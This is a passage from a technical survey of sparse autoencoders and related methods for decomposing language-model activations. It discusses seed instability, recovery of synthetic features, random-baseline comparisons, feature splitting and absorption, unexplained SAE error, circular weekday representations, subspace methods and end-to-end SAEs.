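| Pythia-6.9B | 74.5% | 63.9% | 28.2% | 27.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 59.5% | 47.2% | 31.6% | 21.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 52.2% | 43.5% | 21.0% | 20.8% |

SAEs had lower reconstruction error than PCA in all nine models tested, even though the standard SAEs had to reproduce PC1 within their 64 latents. In GPT-2, choosing components for each token reduced PCA's error by 18 percentage points, and the SAE's error was another 22 points lower, so selection explains only part of the SAE's advantage.

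The budgets are still not exactly equal. Specifying which 64 of GPT-2's components are active takes about 310 bits, compared with about 445 for 64 of the SAE's 3,072 latents. The difference is about the size of four 32-bit numbers, which seems too small to explain the gap.

This is good evidence that sparse dictionaries describe activations more efficiently than principal components do, but it is not evidence that the latents are the model's features. Delisle and Tan also estimate that standard SAEs still miss 12–33% of the content variance.

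### Different dictionaries from different seeds

The instability outside PC1 fits an earlier result. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs with 131,000 latents on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, changing only the random seed. Only 30% of the latents were shared between runs. They found the same problem across three language models, two datasets and several SAE designs. ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty were more stable than TopK SAEs, even at similar sparsity.

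Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful decomposition of the activations but not a complete, universal list of the model's features. A weaker reading is that two training runs could each find a different part of a very long list of real features. In that case, neither dictionary would be complete, and a missing latent would not show that the model lacks the feature.

Different latents may also describe the same subspace. Suppose a feature needs a plane, as the circle of weekdays does. Three latents 120 degrees apart can reproduce any point in the plane with at most two active. Rotating all three by 60 degrees gives an equally good dictionary, but the cosine between each latent and its nearest counterpart is only 0.5. By the usual test, the two dictionaries have no latents in common, although they span the same plane.

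Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that individual SAE latents often failed to recur, but that the unstable ones reflected low-dimensional structure that did. In a synthetic model, SAEs could recover the subspace of a multidimensional feature without consistently learning the same latents within it.

Gerasimov and colleagues also found that stable latents carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction, while unstable ones had little individual effect and mostly responded to rare surface patterns in the text. Despite the instability of GPT-2's most important latents, important latents other than the tiles do tend to be more stable. After Delisle and Tan removed PC1, the ten most important latents in every model recurred at 1.4 to 2.0 times the rate of the whole dictionary.

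### Recovering known features from synthetic data

Agreement between runs is only indirect evidence, because two SAEs could make the same mistake. Korznikov and colleagues tested recovery directly on synthetic data built from known features. The features were 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, and each activation was a sum of about 20 of them, with varying strengths. In one version, all features were equally common. In the other, their frequencies ranged from about 3 in a million activations to 6 in a hundred, to imitate the many rare latents in real SAEs.

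Korznikov and colleagues gave the SAEs an advantage by setting the dictionary size and average number of active latents to their correct values. They compared each true direction with the closest decoder direction and counted a cosine above 0.8 as a match. They tested four designs: TopK, JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka. BatchTopK applies the limit on active latents to a whole batch, so some tokens can use more than others. Matryoshka trains nested dictionaries of increasing size.

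When features occurred with unequal frequencies, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the other three recovered only 7–9%, nearly all of which were among the most common.

A few features can account for much of the variance because some are active far more often than others, and a feature's share of the variance is roughly proportional to how often it is active. The most common 9% of features account for about 59% of the total, and the most common 43% account for nearly 99%. TopK had about five times as many correct directions as the other designs, but its reconstruction score was no better.

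When all features were equally frequent, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three methods explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features; BatchTopK, for example, found 3 of the 3,200.

Such a score is possible because a large random dictionary can approximate almost any vector in 100 dimensions. The closest of 3,200 random directions to a given activation typically has a cosine of about a third with it and accounts for about 11% of its squared length. Repeating this 20 times on the remainder, with equal success each time, would leave only about 10%. An SAE's encoder cannot search step by step like this, but the calculation shows that a dictionary can score highly without containing the true directions.

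#### How realistic is the test?

The test may be too hard because it uses too few dimensions. By a rule of thumb from Barin-Pacela and colleagues' simulations, recovering 20 active features out of 3,200 takes about 200 dimensions, twice as many as Korznikov and colleagues used. By the same rule, Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions are enough for Korznikov and colleagues' SAEs on that model, which have 160 active features out of 73,728 and need about 1,960. However, TopK's near-perfect result when features were equally frequent shows that 100 dimensions were enough to learn the directions, so too few dimensions cannot alone explain why the other designs failed in that setting.

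In another respect the test may be too easy, because its features are independent, while those in real text are often correlated. Korznikov and colleagues argue that correlations would only make recovery harder. They also ran the four designs on SynthSAEBench, a synthetic benchmark with correlated features. With 20 active latents, TopK explained 90% of the variance, and the average cosine between a true feature and its closest latent was 0.64. BatchTopK explained 80%, with an average cosine of 0.32. These results are further evidence of a gap between reconstruction and recovery. But nobody knows whether real features have the structure of either benchmark, so the 7–9% is not a reliable estimate for language models.

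### Baselines with frozen random parts

Real activations come without a list of true features. Korznikov and colleagues instead asked whether ordinary SAEs beat ones that could not learn properly. They trained three restricted versions:

- **Frozen decoder:** the decoder directions stay at their random starting values, and only the rest of the SAE learns.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** each decoder direction can move, but must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting value.
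- **Frozen encoder:** the directions that the encoder reads stay random, while the thresholds and decoder learn.

The soft-frozen version came from an observation about ordinary training. After 5% of the training steps, most decoder directions in a JumpReLU SAE had hardly moved, yet the SAE already explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end of training.

The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs with 160 active latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Probing measures how accurately one or five latents can classify a text; random guessing would score 0.5. Causal editing swaps latent values between words such as "Paris" and "Tokyo" to change one fact, such as the country, without changing others, such as the language spoken there.

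| Version | Explained variance | Probing, 1 latent | Probing, 5 latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Interpretability scores were also close. A language model used short descriptions of the latents to predict whether they were active. Its accuracy was 90% for the fully trained SAE and 88% for the soft-frozen one. With a frozen encoder, about 30% of latents still scored above 70%.

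Korznikov and colleagues overstate their results when they say that the baselines match fully trained SAEs. None of the three baselines is close on every test, and the closest one differs from test to test. In 30 comparisons across two models, the fully trained SAE was significantly better every time on explained variance, 21 times on single-latent probing and 20 times on causal editing. The comparisons used only three seeds per version, so they may also have missed some real differences.

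The baselines are also only partly random. Two of them have a fully trainable encoder, which determines when latents are active, and both interpretability and probing depend on that. The soft-frozen decoder can also learn real features to some extent, since a direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its random start can have a cosine of 0.6 to a real feature, whereas two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. For interpretability and probing, the frozen encoder is the fairest comparison, and it does clearly worse than the fully trained SAE.

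Some of the tests barely distinguish good dictionaries from useless ones. On Llama-3-8B, one frozen JumpReLU SAE explained none of the variance and classified texts no better than chance, but it scored 0.485 on causal editing, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained SAE. The editing score averages success at changing the target fact with success at preserving the others, so an edit that does nothing can score about 0.5.

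These results are therefore better evidence against the tests than against SAEs, and Korznikov and colleagues present them that way. But they weaken any claim that an SAE has found a model's features if that claim is based on clear latent descriptions or a good probing score.

### Feature splitting and absorption

In the synthetic test, every feature was independent of the others. Real features often form hierarchies. When they do, the sparsest dictionary can be wrong even if training works perfectly. Chanin and colleagues studied two such effects, feature splitting and feature absorption, in *A is for Absorption* (2025).

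Feature splitting replaces a general feature with several specific ones. Suppose a model represents legal language by adding $p$ to the activation, and also adds $q$ for contracts or $-q$ for court judgments, where $p$ and $q$ are orthogonal with lengths 1 and 0.5. A faithful dictionary has latents for $p$, $q$ and $-q$, and uses two of them on every legal text. A split dictionary has one latent along $p + q$ and another along $p - q$, and uses only one per text. Both reconstruct the activation exactly, but the L1 penalty is lower for the split dictionary (proportional to 1.12) than for the faithful one (1.5).

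Splitting can be useful when a researcher wants to distinguish contracts from judgments. But the split dictionary has no latent for legal language in general, even if the model's later layers read $p$ directly. Someone who finds only the contract latent could wrongly conclude that the model treats contracts as a separate subject.

Feature absorption leaves the general latent in place but makes it fail on particular cases. Suppose a model adds $a$ for any word beginning with S and also adds $b$ for the word "snake", where $a$ and $b$ are orthogonal and have length 1. The activation is $a$ for "table salt" at the word "salt", and $a + b$ for "snake". A faithful dictionary uses both latents on "snake". An absorbing one gives "snake" its own latent along $a + b$ and switches the S latent off:

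| Dictionary | Active on "salt" | Active on "snake" | L1 penalty on "snake" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | $a$ | $a$ and $b$ | 2 |
| Absorbing | $a$ | $(a + b)/\sqrt{2}$ | 1.41 |

An ordinary encoder can make the S latent output 1 for "salt" and 0 for "snake" by reading along $a - b$. The reconstruction is still exact, with fewer active latents and a lower L1 penalty than with the faithful dictionary. With TopK, the latent this frees up can reduce the error elsewhere.

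A researcher who checked the S latent on a few dozen words would probably describe it as "words beginning with S" and miss the exception. Comparing decoder directions would not reveal it either, because the latent still points exactly along $a$. The error is in when the latent activates, so finding it requires testing the latent on many words that begin with S, including rare ones.

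## What sparse autoencoders leave unexplained

Splitting and absorption can occur even in a dictionary that reconstructs every activation exactly. Real dictionaries also fail to reconstruct part of each activation. That part is the SAE's error,

$$e(x) = x - \hat{x}.$$

If the error consists of features that the dictionary was too small to include, a larger dictionary should remove it. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) tested this by measuring how much of the error a linear function of the activation can predict. Such a function predicted about half of the error, and in the middle layers the rest hardly shrank as dictionaries grew.

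### Linear and nonlinear error

Engels and colleagues used published SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. On 150,000 activations, they fitted a matrix $B$ and an offset $c$ to make $Bx + c$ as close as possible to $e(x)$, then checked the prediction on another 97,000. They left out the first 200 tokens of every text, which are easier for SAEs to reconstruct. This also excluded the massive activations at the first token.

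The linear function predicted between 15% and 72% of the error, depending on the SAE. It predicted less for larger dictionaries and for SAEs with more active latents per token. The squared length of the error was easier to predict, and a single direction typically accounted for 70–95% of its variation.

A linear function of the activation $x$ can perfectly predict the error from some missing features. If the dictionary has no latent for a direction $f$ that is orthogonal to all the other features, the error is $(f \cdot x)f = ff^{\top}x$, which is linear in $x$. Errors that the encoder introduces are harder to predict linearly because the encoder is nonlinear. Suppose a feature's value is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and its JumpReLU latent has a threshold of 0.5. The SAE loses the feature's whole value below the threshold and nothing above it. The best linear prediction accounts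 for only 20% of the variance of this error.

In the middle layers of the Gemma models, enlarging the dictionary at a fixed number of active latents reduced only the linear error. The nonlinear error stayed at about the same share of the total variance, even though the largest dictionaries were many times the size of the smallest. In other layers the nonlinear error fell somewhat, but there were too few SAEs to establish a trend. Larger and smaller dictionaries also did badly on mostly the same tokens.

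Engels and colleagues conclude that the linear error consists largely of features the dictionary has not yet learned, and that the nonlinear error probably does not. To test this, they trained a new SAE on each part. The SAE trained on the nonlinear error left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear error, and its latents were about 5 percentage points less interpretable. These differences are small. Both parts of the error raised the model's loss roughly in proportion to their size, so the nonlinear part also affects the model's predictions.

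The nonlinear error may come from inaccurate dictionary directions, or from content that is not a sparse sum of directions. A weak encoder does not seem to be the main cause. When Engels and colleagues kept the dictionary but replaced the encoder with a step-by-step solver, the total unexplained variance fell by 3–5%, but the nonlinear error barely changed.

Superposition also blurs the split between linear and nonlinear error, because it can make a missing feature look nonlinear. In the earlier example of five features in a plane, with one active at a time, if the dictionary lacks only feature 1, the error is $w_1$ when feature 1 is active and zero otherwise. The best linear prediction of this error accounts for exactly half its variance, because the other four features also have nonzero dot products with $w_1$. The other half would count as nonlinear error, even though all of the error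 comes from the missing feature.

Engels and colleagues ran into a similar problem when they tested their method on synthetic activations with known amounts of added noise. The method estimated the noise well when they built the activations from an SAE's own latents. It failed, even without noise, when they used sums of about 100 random directions out of 100,000 in a 4,000-dimensional space.

Besides missing latents, linear error can come from a component that is always present and fills a fixed subspace. Such a component would be linearly predictable, but a sparse dictionary would need many active latents to reproduce it. Engels and colleagues suggest giving SAEs a small dense channel for this content, which would in effect run a linear subspace method alongside the dictionary.

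The flat nonlinear error is good evidence that larger dictionaries alone will not explain everything in these layers, but much weaker evidence about how many features are still missing.

### Days and months on a circle

Some features may not fit an SAE dictionary of single directions because they need more than one dimension. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, searched for such features in GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B. They grouped SAE latents with similar directions, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and ran PCA on the results. For one group in layer 7 of GPT-2, the days of the week lay on a circle in calendar order. Other groups showed the same pattern for the months and for the years of the twentieth century. Mistral also had circles for days and months.

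Two one-dimensional features can also share a plane. To rule this out, Engels and colleagues checked whether any rotation of the plane made its two coordinates independent, or put many of the points close to zero on one axis. Neither is true of a circle, so it counts as a single two-dimensional feature. Out of 1,000 groups in GPT-2 ranked by these measures, the group for days came 9th, years 15th and months 28th. Few of the other high-ranking groups had a clear meaning, so it is not known how common such features are.

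The team then tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 answered only 8 and 10 correctly, even though it also has the circles.

For the intervention, Engels and colleagues trained a linear probe to find the plane of the circle within the top five principal components of the prompts' activations. At the token for the day, they moved the point in this plane to the position of a different day and replaced everything outside the plane with its average over all the prompts, so the point on the circle was the only information about the day left at that token. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation, and usually more than replacing all five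 principal components. When they moved the point elsewhere inside and outside the circle, the answer depended mainly on its angle.

The plane from the SAE group worked nearly as well. In layer 8 of Mistral, it raised the new answer's score above the original's by 2.01 on average, compared with 2.58 for the probe's plane. The SAE's plane was much more robust across layers, giving a difference of 2.32 when used unchanged in layer 6, where the layer 8 probe had almost no effect.

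These interventions show that later layers read the day from the circle, but the models may not do the arithmetic by moving around it. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama-3.1-8B computes "six months after August" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February. When they copied the sum from the prompt "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". Copying in the other direction made it answer 14. The sum appears at the last token in layer 18, but they could not reliably find a circle there until layers 22 to 25. The circle stores the input and later the answer, while a general addition mechanism computes the sum.

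### Why SAEs use many latents for one circle

Three latents 120 degrees apart are enough to cover a circle, but training rewards sparsity, and more latents make the description sparser.

Suppose the circle has radius 1, its points are equally likely, and $n$ latents point in evenly spaced directions. If only one latent can be active at a time, the error is the distance from the point to the line along the nearest latent's direction. If two can be active, the reconstruction is exact, but the L1 penalty depends on how far apart the latents are.

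| Latents on the circle | Squared length missed with one active latent | Average L1 penalty with two active latents |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 29% | 1.65 |
| 7 | 6.4% | 1.07 |
| 12 | 2.3% | 1.02 |
| 24 | 0.6% | 1.01 |

Both columns improve as latents are added, so an SAE with spare latents will cover the circle with many local ones. Each then responds to a short arc and might be described as "Tuesday" or "early April". These descriptions can all be accurate without any of them mentioning the circle. Engels and colleagues grouped latents by the similarity of their directions, which works because so many latents share the circle that neighbours point in similar directions. Neighbours have a cosine of 0.87 when there are 12 latents, but with only three, every cosine would be −0.5 and the method would not group them.

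PCA, by contrast, can represent the plane with two directions but cannot find it in ordinary text. Suppose one token in 1,000 is a weekday, the circle has a radius of 5, and everything else produces a variance of about 1 in every direction. Over all tokens, the circle adds only 0.0125 to the variance along each axis of its plane, far too little to stand out among hundreds of directions. If PCA is run only on weekday tokens, the circle adds 12.5 along each axis, and the first two principal components span the plane.

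The researcher therefore has to isolate the right tokens first, and even then PCA shows whatever varies most among them. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) ran PCA on the weekday tokens of Llama-3.1-8B in sentences of the form "It was {time} on {day}." The first principal component was almost entirely the time of day, and the circle of weekdays appeared in the second and third. In the search on GPT-2 and Mistral, the SAE isolated the right tokens, so nobody had to think of weekdays in advance.

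### Seven points or a continuous curve

Seven local latents, one for each day, distort the circle of weekdays if the positions between days also have meaning, because they cut a continuous quantity into arbitrary pieces. They lose little except the arrangement of the days if the model uses only seven points on the circle. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" moved Mistral's activation towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" moved it towards Tuesday, which suggested that the circle is continuous.

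Gupta and colleagues found the same kind of shift in Llama-3.1-8B. It was at most about 6 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "notably dusty", caused shifts of similar size. They then asked the model to complete sentences like "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the activation halfway to the next day along the circle changed the predicted time by less than 0.02 hours. Moving it the same distance in a direction outside the plane changed the prediction by one to two hours.

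Prompts that left the day uncertain, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", did not fill the gaps between days on the circle either. Activations mostly moved from one of the two days towards the centre of the circle instead of along the arc between them. In ordinary web text, the preceding words shifted the activations for all seven days together. After Gupta and colleagues subtracted this common shift, the activations formed seven separate clusters.

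They also moved the layer 2 activation around the circle at constant speed. The model's later activations changed slowly near each day and quickly between days, as one would expect of seven discrete states. The weekday names in the output explain part of this pattern, and low sensitivity may not mark the positions a model normally uses. But the four tests agree, and for weekdays I find the seven-point reading more convincing. It may not hold for continuous quantities such as temperature or colour.

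In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) studied a wider range of curves, including ages, temperatures and colours in layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B. An SAE can describe a curve with a small group of latents that are all active along the whole curve, or with many latents that each cover a short stretch. Bhalla and colleagues found a mixture of the two, which they call dilution. Some latents respond to a narrow range of values, others to a broad one, and many overlap.

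In synthetic data with known curves in 128 dimensions, the small groups formed best with about four active latents per input. With fewer, the SAE scattered each curve over unrelated latents, and with many more, it used redundant ones. Different curves need different numbers of dimensions, so a single setting is unlikely to suit every feature in a language model.

Curves could also explain why latents often don't recur between training runs, as in the example of the rotated weekday latents. They may be why single latents steer poorly, since amplifying one local latent pushes the activation off the curve. Bhalla and colleagues propose these explanations but don't show how much of the instability or poor steering curves account for.

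Their remedy is to look for groups of latents after training, based on which ones tend to be active together and which tend to exclude each other. This recovered the synthetic curves, but it is unreliable when latents respond to several curves. A more direct approach is to change the dictionary, as the block-sparse featurizer introduced in *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) does. Its entries are small subspaces instead of single directions, so one entry can hold a whole circle. In *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026) report that it still shows some feature splitting and can merge separate features into one entry.

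### Separate subspaces for separate variables

Under some conditions, a linear subspace description fits a model's activations very well. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, trained small GPT-2-style transformers on synthetic sequences generated by five hidden processes running in parallel. At every step, each process produced one symbol, and each combination of five symbols had its own token. The training data contained 432 distinct tokens, with nothing to indicate that each one stood for five symbols.

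To predict the next token, the model has to track the state of each of the five processes. Each state takes two numbers, so tracking the processes separately takes 10 dimensions, while tracking all the joint possibilities would take $3^5 - 1 = 242$. During training, the number of principal components needed to explain 95% of the variance fell to about 10, compared with 135 for the joint version. The five processes occupied nearly orthogonal subspaces. A model with 480 dimensions, enough for the joint version, gave similar results.

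Shai and colleagues also made the processes depend on each other, so that tracking each one separately could not fully capture them. The models still learned to track them separately first and added dimensions later. This suggests that models generally tend to use separate subspaces, at least when they are small and trained on artificial data.

The sequences suit PCA because all five processes matter at every token and little else varies. A sparse autoencoder's main assumption, that only a few features are active at once, fails here because every process is always active. But PCA gives only the combined 10-dimensional space. To find the subspace for each process, Shai and colleagues used the known states of the processes, which nobody has for real text.

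*Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (Huang and Hahn, 2026) describes a way to find such boundaries from activations alone. The method, neighbour distance minimization, rotates the activation space and divides the rotated coordinates into blocks. It then adjusts the rotation so that, within each block, every activation lies as close as possible to its nearest neighbour.

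Suppose an activation stores a weekday in one plane and a month in another. All activations fall on 7 points in the weekday plane and 12 in the month plane. A plane that takes one axis from each can contain up to 84 different points, so a typical activation is further from its nearest neighbour there. Minimizing nearest-neighbour distance therefore favours putting weekdays and months in separate planes. The method starts with small subspaces of equal size and merges any two that still share a lot of information.

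This approach is compatible with superposition. In a toy model with 40 features in 12 dimensions, Huang and Hahn divided the features into two groups of 20 and allowed at most one feature from each group to be active at a time. The model stored the two groups in orthogonal subspaces and used superposition within each. In a language model, the possible values of the previous token are mutually exclusive in the same way. A large dictionary and a small set of orthogonal subspaces could therefore both correctly describe the same activations.

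In GPT-2 small, Huang and Hahn used five pieces of information that earlier research had located in the model's computation, such as the previous token or the name of a sentence's subject. They swapped each subspace's content between texts and used the Gini coefficient to measure how concentrated the effect on the output was in one subspace. The coefficient is 0 if all subspaces have equal effects and close to 1 if a single subspace has nearly all the effect.

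| Method | Effect as measured | Effect per dimension | Effect per unit of variance | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour distance | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Groups of SAE latents | 0.68 | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| PCA, better ordering | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Random directions | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.21 |

Neighbour distance has the best average, but without the adjustments for size and variance it scores the same as groups of SAE latents. PCA is clearly worse with or without them. The adjustments are reasonable, since a very large subspace can dominate just by containing most of the activation. Huang and Hahn also picked their method's best settings using these same tests, which probably inflates its scores.

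They also applied the method to Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-2-2B, with prompts that first claim Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature and then ask which prize he won. In Qwen, a 256-dimensional subspace affected whether the model used its own knowledge ("Physics"), and a 64-dimensional one affected whether it copied the claim. The subspaces are coarse, starting at 32 dimensions, and some of the smaller ones had no clear meaning.

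### Chaining latents through GPT-2 small

A full explanation of an output should connect features across layers, so that one can follow how the model got from the text to its prediction. In a post on the forum LessWrong, David Udell describes an attempt to do this for GPT-2 small with SAEs at successive points in the network. For each latent with value $f$, he and his collaborators estimated its contribution to the loss $L$ as

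$$f \cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial f}.$$

They kept the latents with the largest contributions at each point and used derivatives again to estimate how much each one acted through later latents. An early latent can affect a late one directly or through a latent in between, so they subtracted the indirect effects to avoid counting them twice. This produced a graph leading from early latents to the predicted token.

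They tried this on five prompts. The table shows what the most important final latent promoted in each case.

| Prompt | GPT-2's top prediction | What the top latent promoted |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright (C | ")", 82% | closing parentheses and forms of "be" |
| The biggest name in basketball is Michael | "Jordan", 81% | surnames of various Michaels |
| Make America Great | "Again", 95% | capitalized transition words |
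| To be or not to be, that is the | "question", 6% | "question" |
| Good morning starshine, the Earth says | "hello", 9% | code |

Udell counts only the parenthesis and "question" latents as correctly predicting the next token. Even for these, the earlier latents cannot explain why the model made either prediction, because two such different predictions share most of their strongest inputs. The three strongest inputs to the parenthesis latent were two latents with no clear meaning and one for casual exclamations. The "question" latent had similar inputs, including two of the same three.

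Individual latents were easier to interpret than the connections between them. Removing a latent with a clear meaning usually had a sensible effect on the output. The graph sometimes showed that a particular attention layer mattered for a token, but it did not explain why each step happened.

One likely cause is that gaps multiply across layers. Suppose the latents at each layer account for 80% of what determines the important latents in the next. An explanation traced back two layers then covers 64%, and one traced back twelve layers covers only 7%. The real loss may be smaller, because the residual stream lets an early latent act directly on a late one. But the errors are hard to fill in from neighbouring layers. Engels, Smith and Tegmark could predict at most about 10% of the SAE's error in layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B from the SAE outputs of the components that feed into that layer.

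If the reconstructions replace the real activations, the errors also accumulate inside the model. Let $e_\ell$ be the new error that the SAE makes at layer $\ell$, $E_\ell$ the total error so far, and $J_\ell$ the Jacobian from that layer to the next. To first order,

$$E_{\ell+1} \approx J_\ell E_\ell + e_{\ell+1}.$$

The earlier SAE's error stays in the residual stream unless a later layer cancels it. The next SAE may also add a larger error than usual, because it was trained on real activations and now receives distorted ones.

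Connections between latents in different layers could be unclear even without reconstruction errors. Each layer's SAE learns its dictionary separately, so one layer may have a single latent for legal language while the next has separate ones for contracts and judgments. A graph of these connections would then show differences between dictionaries as if they were steps in the model's reasoning.

These causes cannot be separated in this experiment, and the derivatives may also have contributed to the failure, since they miss saturated effects. The evidence is also limited to five prompts on one small model. Udell attributes the failure to approximating each layer separately, and points to Anthropic's later work, which used dictionaries spanning several layers to trace how Claude adds two-digit numbers. But that work also used a far more capable model, so it is unclear whether the model or the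 dictionaries made the difference.

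## Training dictionaries on what the model computes

Each dictionary in Udell's graphs learned from the activations at a single point in the network. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, the 2025 essay from Apollo Research, argues that every method of this kind, including PCA and sparse autoencoders, finds features of the activations, which need not be features of the model.

Features of the activations are the parts that describe the activations most compactly, for instance in the fewest bits. Features of the model are the parts the model uses in its computation. The essay suggests finding these by choosing the decomposition that makes the whole network's causal graph simplest. The two kinds of features can differ because text has far more regularities than a finite model can learn to use, and many of the unused ones still appear in the activations.

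### Coloured shapes

In one of the essay's examples, a model represents blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles. Later layers read colour and shape independently, so colour and shape are the model's features. If each of the four properties has its own orthogonal direction of length 1, the activation for a red square is the sum of "red" and "square". Two different dictionaries, each with four latents, reproduce every activation exactly:

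| Dictionary | Latents | Active on a red square | L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | blue, red, square, circle | 2 | 2 |
| Combined | blue square, red square, blue circle, red circle | 1 | 1.41 |

Training for sparsity favours the combined dictionary, whether the penalty counts active latents or adds up their values. The same preference causes splitting and absorption. According to the essay, no adjustment of the penalty can be relied on to fix this, because the activations alone don't determine which dictionary is right. If the later layers had separate weights for each of the four combinations, the activations could be identical, but the combined dictionary would be the right one.

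Separate latents are sparser than combined ones when several properties of each kind are present at once, as a co-author points out in the essay's comments. If three of each kind are present, a dictionary of separate latents needs six active latents, while a dictionary with a latent for every pair needs nine. Even then, the model might be using the pairs.

### Ten neurons that compute a square

Another example is an MLP with ten hidden neurons that takes a number $x$ and approximates $x^2$. Each neuron computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(ax + b)$ with its own $a$ and $b$, and the output is a weighted sum of the ten values. The next layer therefore depends on only one direction in the ten-dimensional space, the vector of output weights.

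In a symmetric version, five neurons compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(x - t)$ for $t = 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8$, and the other five compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x - t)$ for the same values of $t$. With an output weight of 0.2 on the two neurons with $t = 0$ and 0.4 on the rest, the output stays within 0.01 of $x^2$ for $x$ between $-1$ and $1$. If $x$ is uniformly distributed on that range, the variance of the ten neurons' activations divides as follows.

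| Direction | Share of variance | Cosine with the output weights |
|---|---|---|
| First principal component | 72% | 0 |
| Second principal component | 25% | 0.80 |
| Output weights | 16% | 1 |

The first component mostly tracks $x$, including its sign, which doesn't affect the output. The second is closer to the right direction but still 37 degrees off. A sparse autoencoder would do no better, because its latents would cover different ranges of $x$ along the curve that the activations trace.

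The example also illustrates Bushnaq's claim that a model's features don't have to form a dictionary for its activations. The next layer can recover $x^2$ with a dot product, but the activation is not $x^2$ times a fixed direction, so a single latent for $x^2$ could not reconstruct it.

One reader of the essay noted that gradients solve this case, since the gradient of the output with respect to the ten values is always the vector of output weights. The answer can also be read from the output matrix, as acknowledged in the essay. In the essay's harder version, 40,000 neurons compute 80,000 such functions, with ten neurons used for each, and write the results to a 10,000-dimensional residual stream. The ten-dimensional subspaces must then overlap, and no single row of weights identifies the direction that matters in each. An SAE might find directions that seem related to particular tasks but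 interact with the next layer in very complicated ways.

### Objections to the argument

One reader objected that a dictionary can be useful even if it divides features differently from the model. Someone who has latents for "red square" and "red circle" knows that the model represents red things, and can find the effect of redness from what both latents do downstream. A co-author replied that the whole purpose of a decomposition is to work out the features, and that the same defence would apply to individual neurons, since they reproduce the activations perfectly and one could also work out their features by studying the later layers.

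The reader answered that people can understand "red square" but usually not a neuron. That is a fair point about the coloured shapes, but it is weaker for the ten neurons, where an SAE may find no direction with a clear meaning.

Another objection is that interventions can show whether the model uses a direction. The essay treats this as partial evidence, but a direction that is merely close to a real feature could pass the same test. Interventions also need a candidate direction to test, and the essay criticizes the method that proposes candidates.

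The essay acknowledges that its argument is not conclusive, which is why its title includes "may". Its examples show that activations can be ambiguous, but not how often this happens in language models. It recommends giving the decomposition more information about the network, and researchers have tried several ways of doing so.

### End-to-end sparse autoencoders

The most direct way is to train the autoencoder on the model's output. Braun and colleagues insert the reconstruction into the network, run the remaining layers with their weights frozen, and compare the resulting next-token probabilities $\hat{p}$ with the original ones $p$. The loss is

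$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{e2e}} = \mathrm{KL}(\hat{p}, p) + \phi \sum_i |\hat{z}_i|,$$

where the KL divergence is zero if the two sets of probabilities match and grows as they differ. Nothing in this loss requires the reconstruction to resemble the activation. The SAE could therefore produce the right output by a route that the model never uses. To discourage this, a second version adds the squared error at every later layer:

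$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{e2e+ds}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{e2e}} + \frac{\beta}{L - \ell} \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L-1} \lVert \hat{x}_k - x_k \rVert^2.$$

Here $\ell$ is the SAE's layer, $L$ is the number of layers, and $\hat{x}_k$ is the model's activation at layer $k$ after the replacement.

The main experiments used GPT-2 small, with dictionaries of 46,080 latents. The table compares three SAEs that raise the model's loss by similar amounts when spliced in at layer 6. Relative length is the average length of the reconstruction divided by that of the original activation, leaving out the first token.

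| Training target | Active latents per token | Latents in use | Splice cost | Relative length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 69 | 26,000 | 0.145 | 0.92 |
| Output | 28 | 22,000 | 0.144 | 0.31 |
| Output and later layers | 37 | 15,000 | 0.125 | 0.56 |

Both end-to-end versions need far fewer active latents than standard SAEs for about the same increase in the model's loss when reconstructions replace the original activations. They took 2 to 3.5 times as long to train, but the extra computation doesn't explain the advantage, because standard SAEs hardly improved with larger dictionaries or twice the data.

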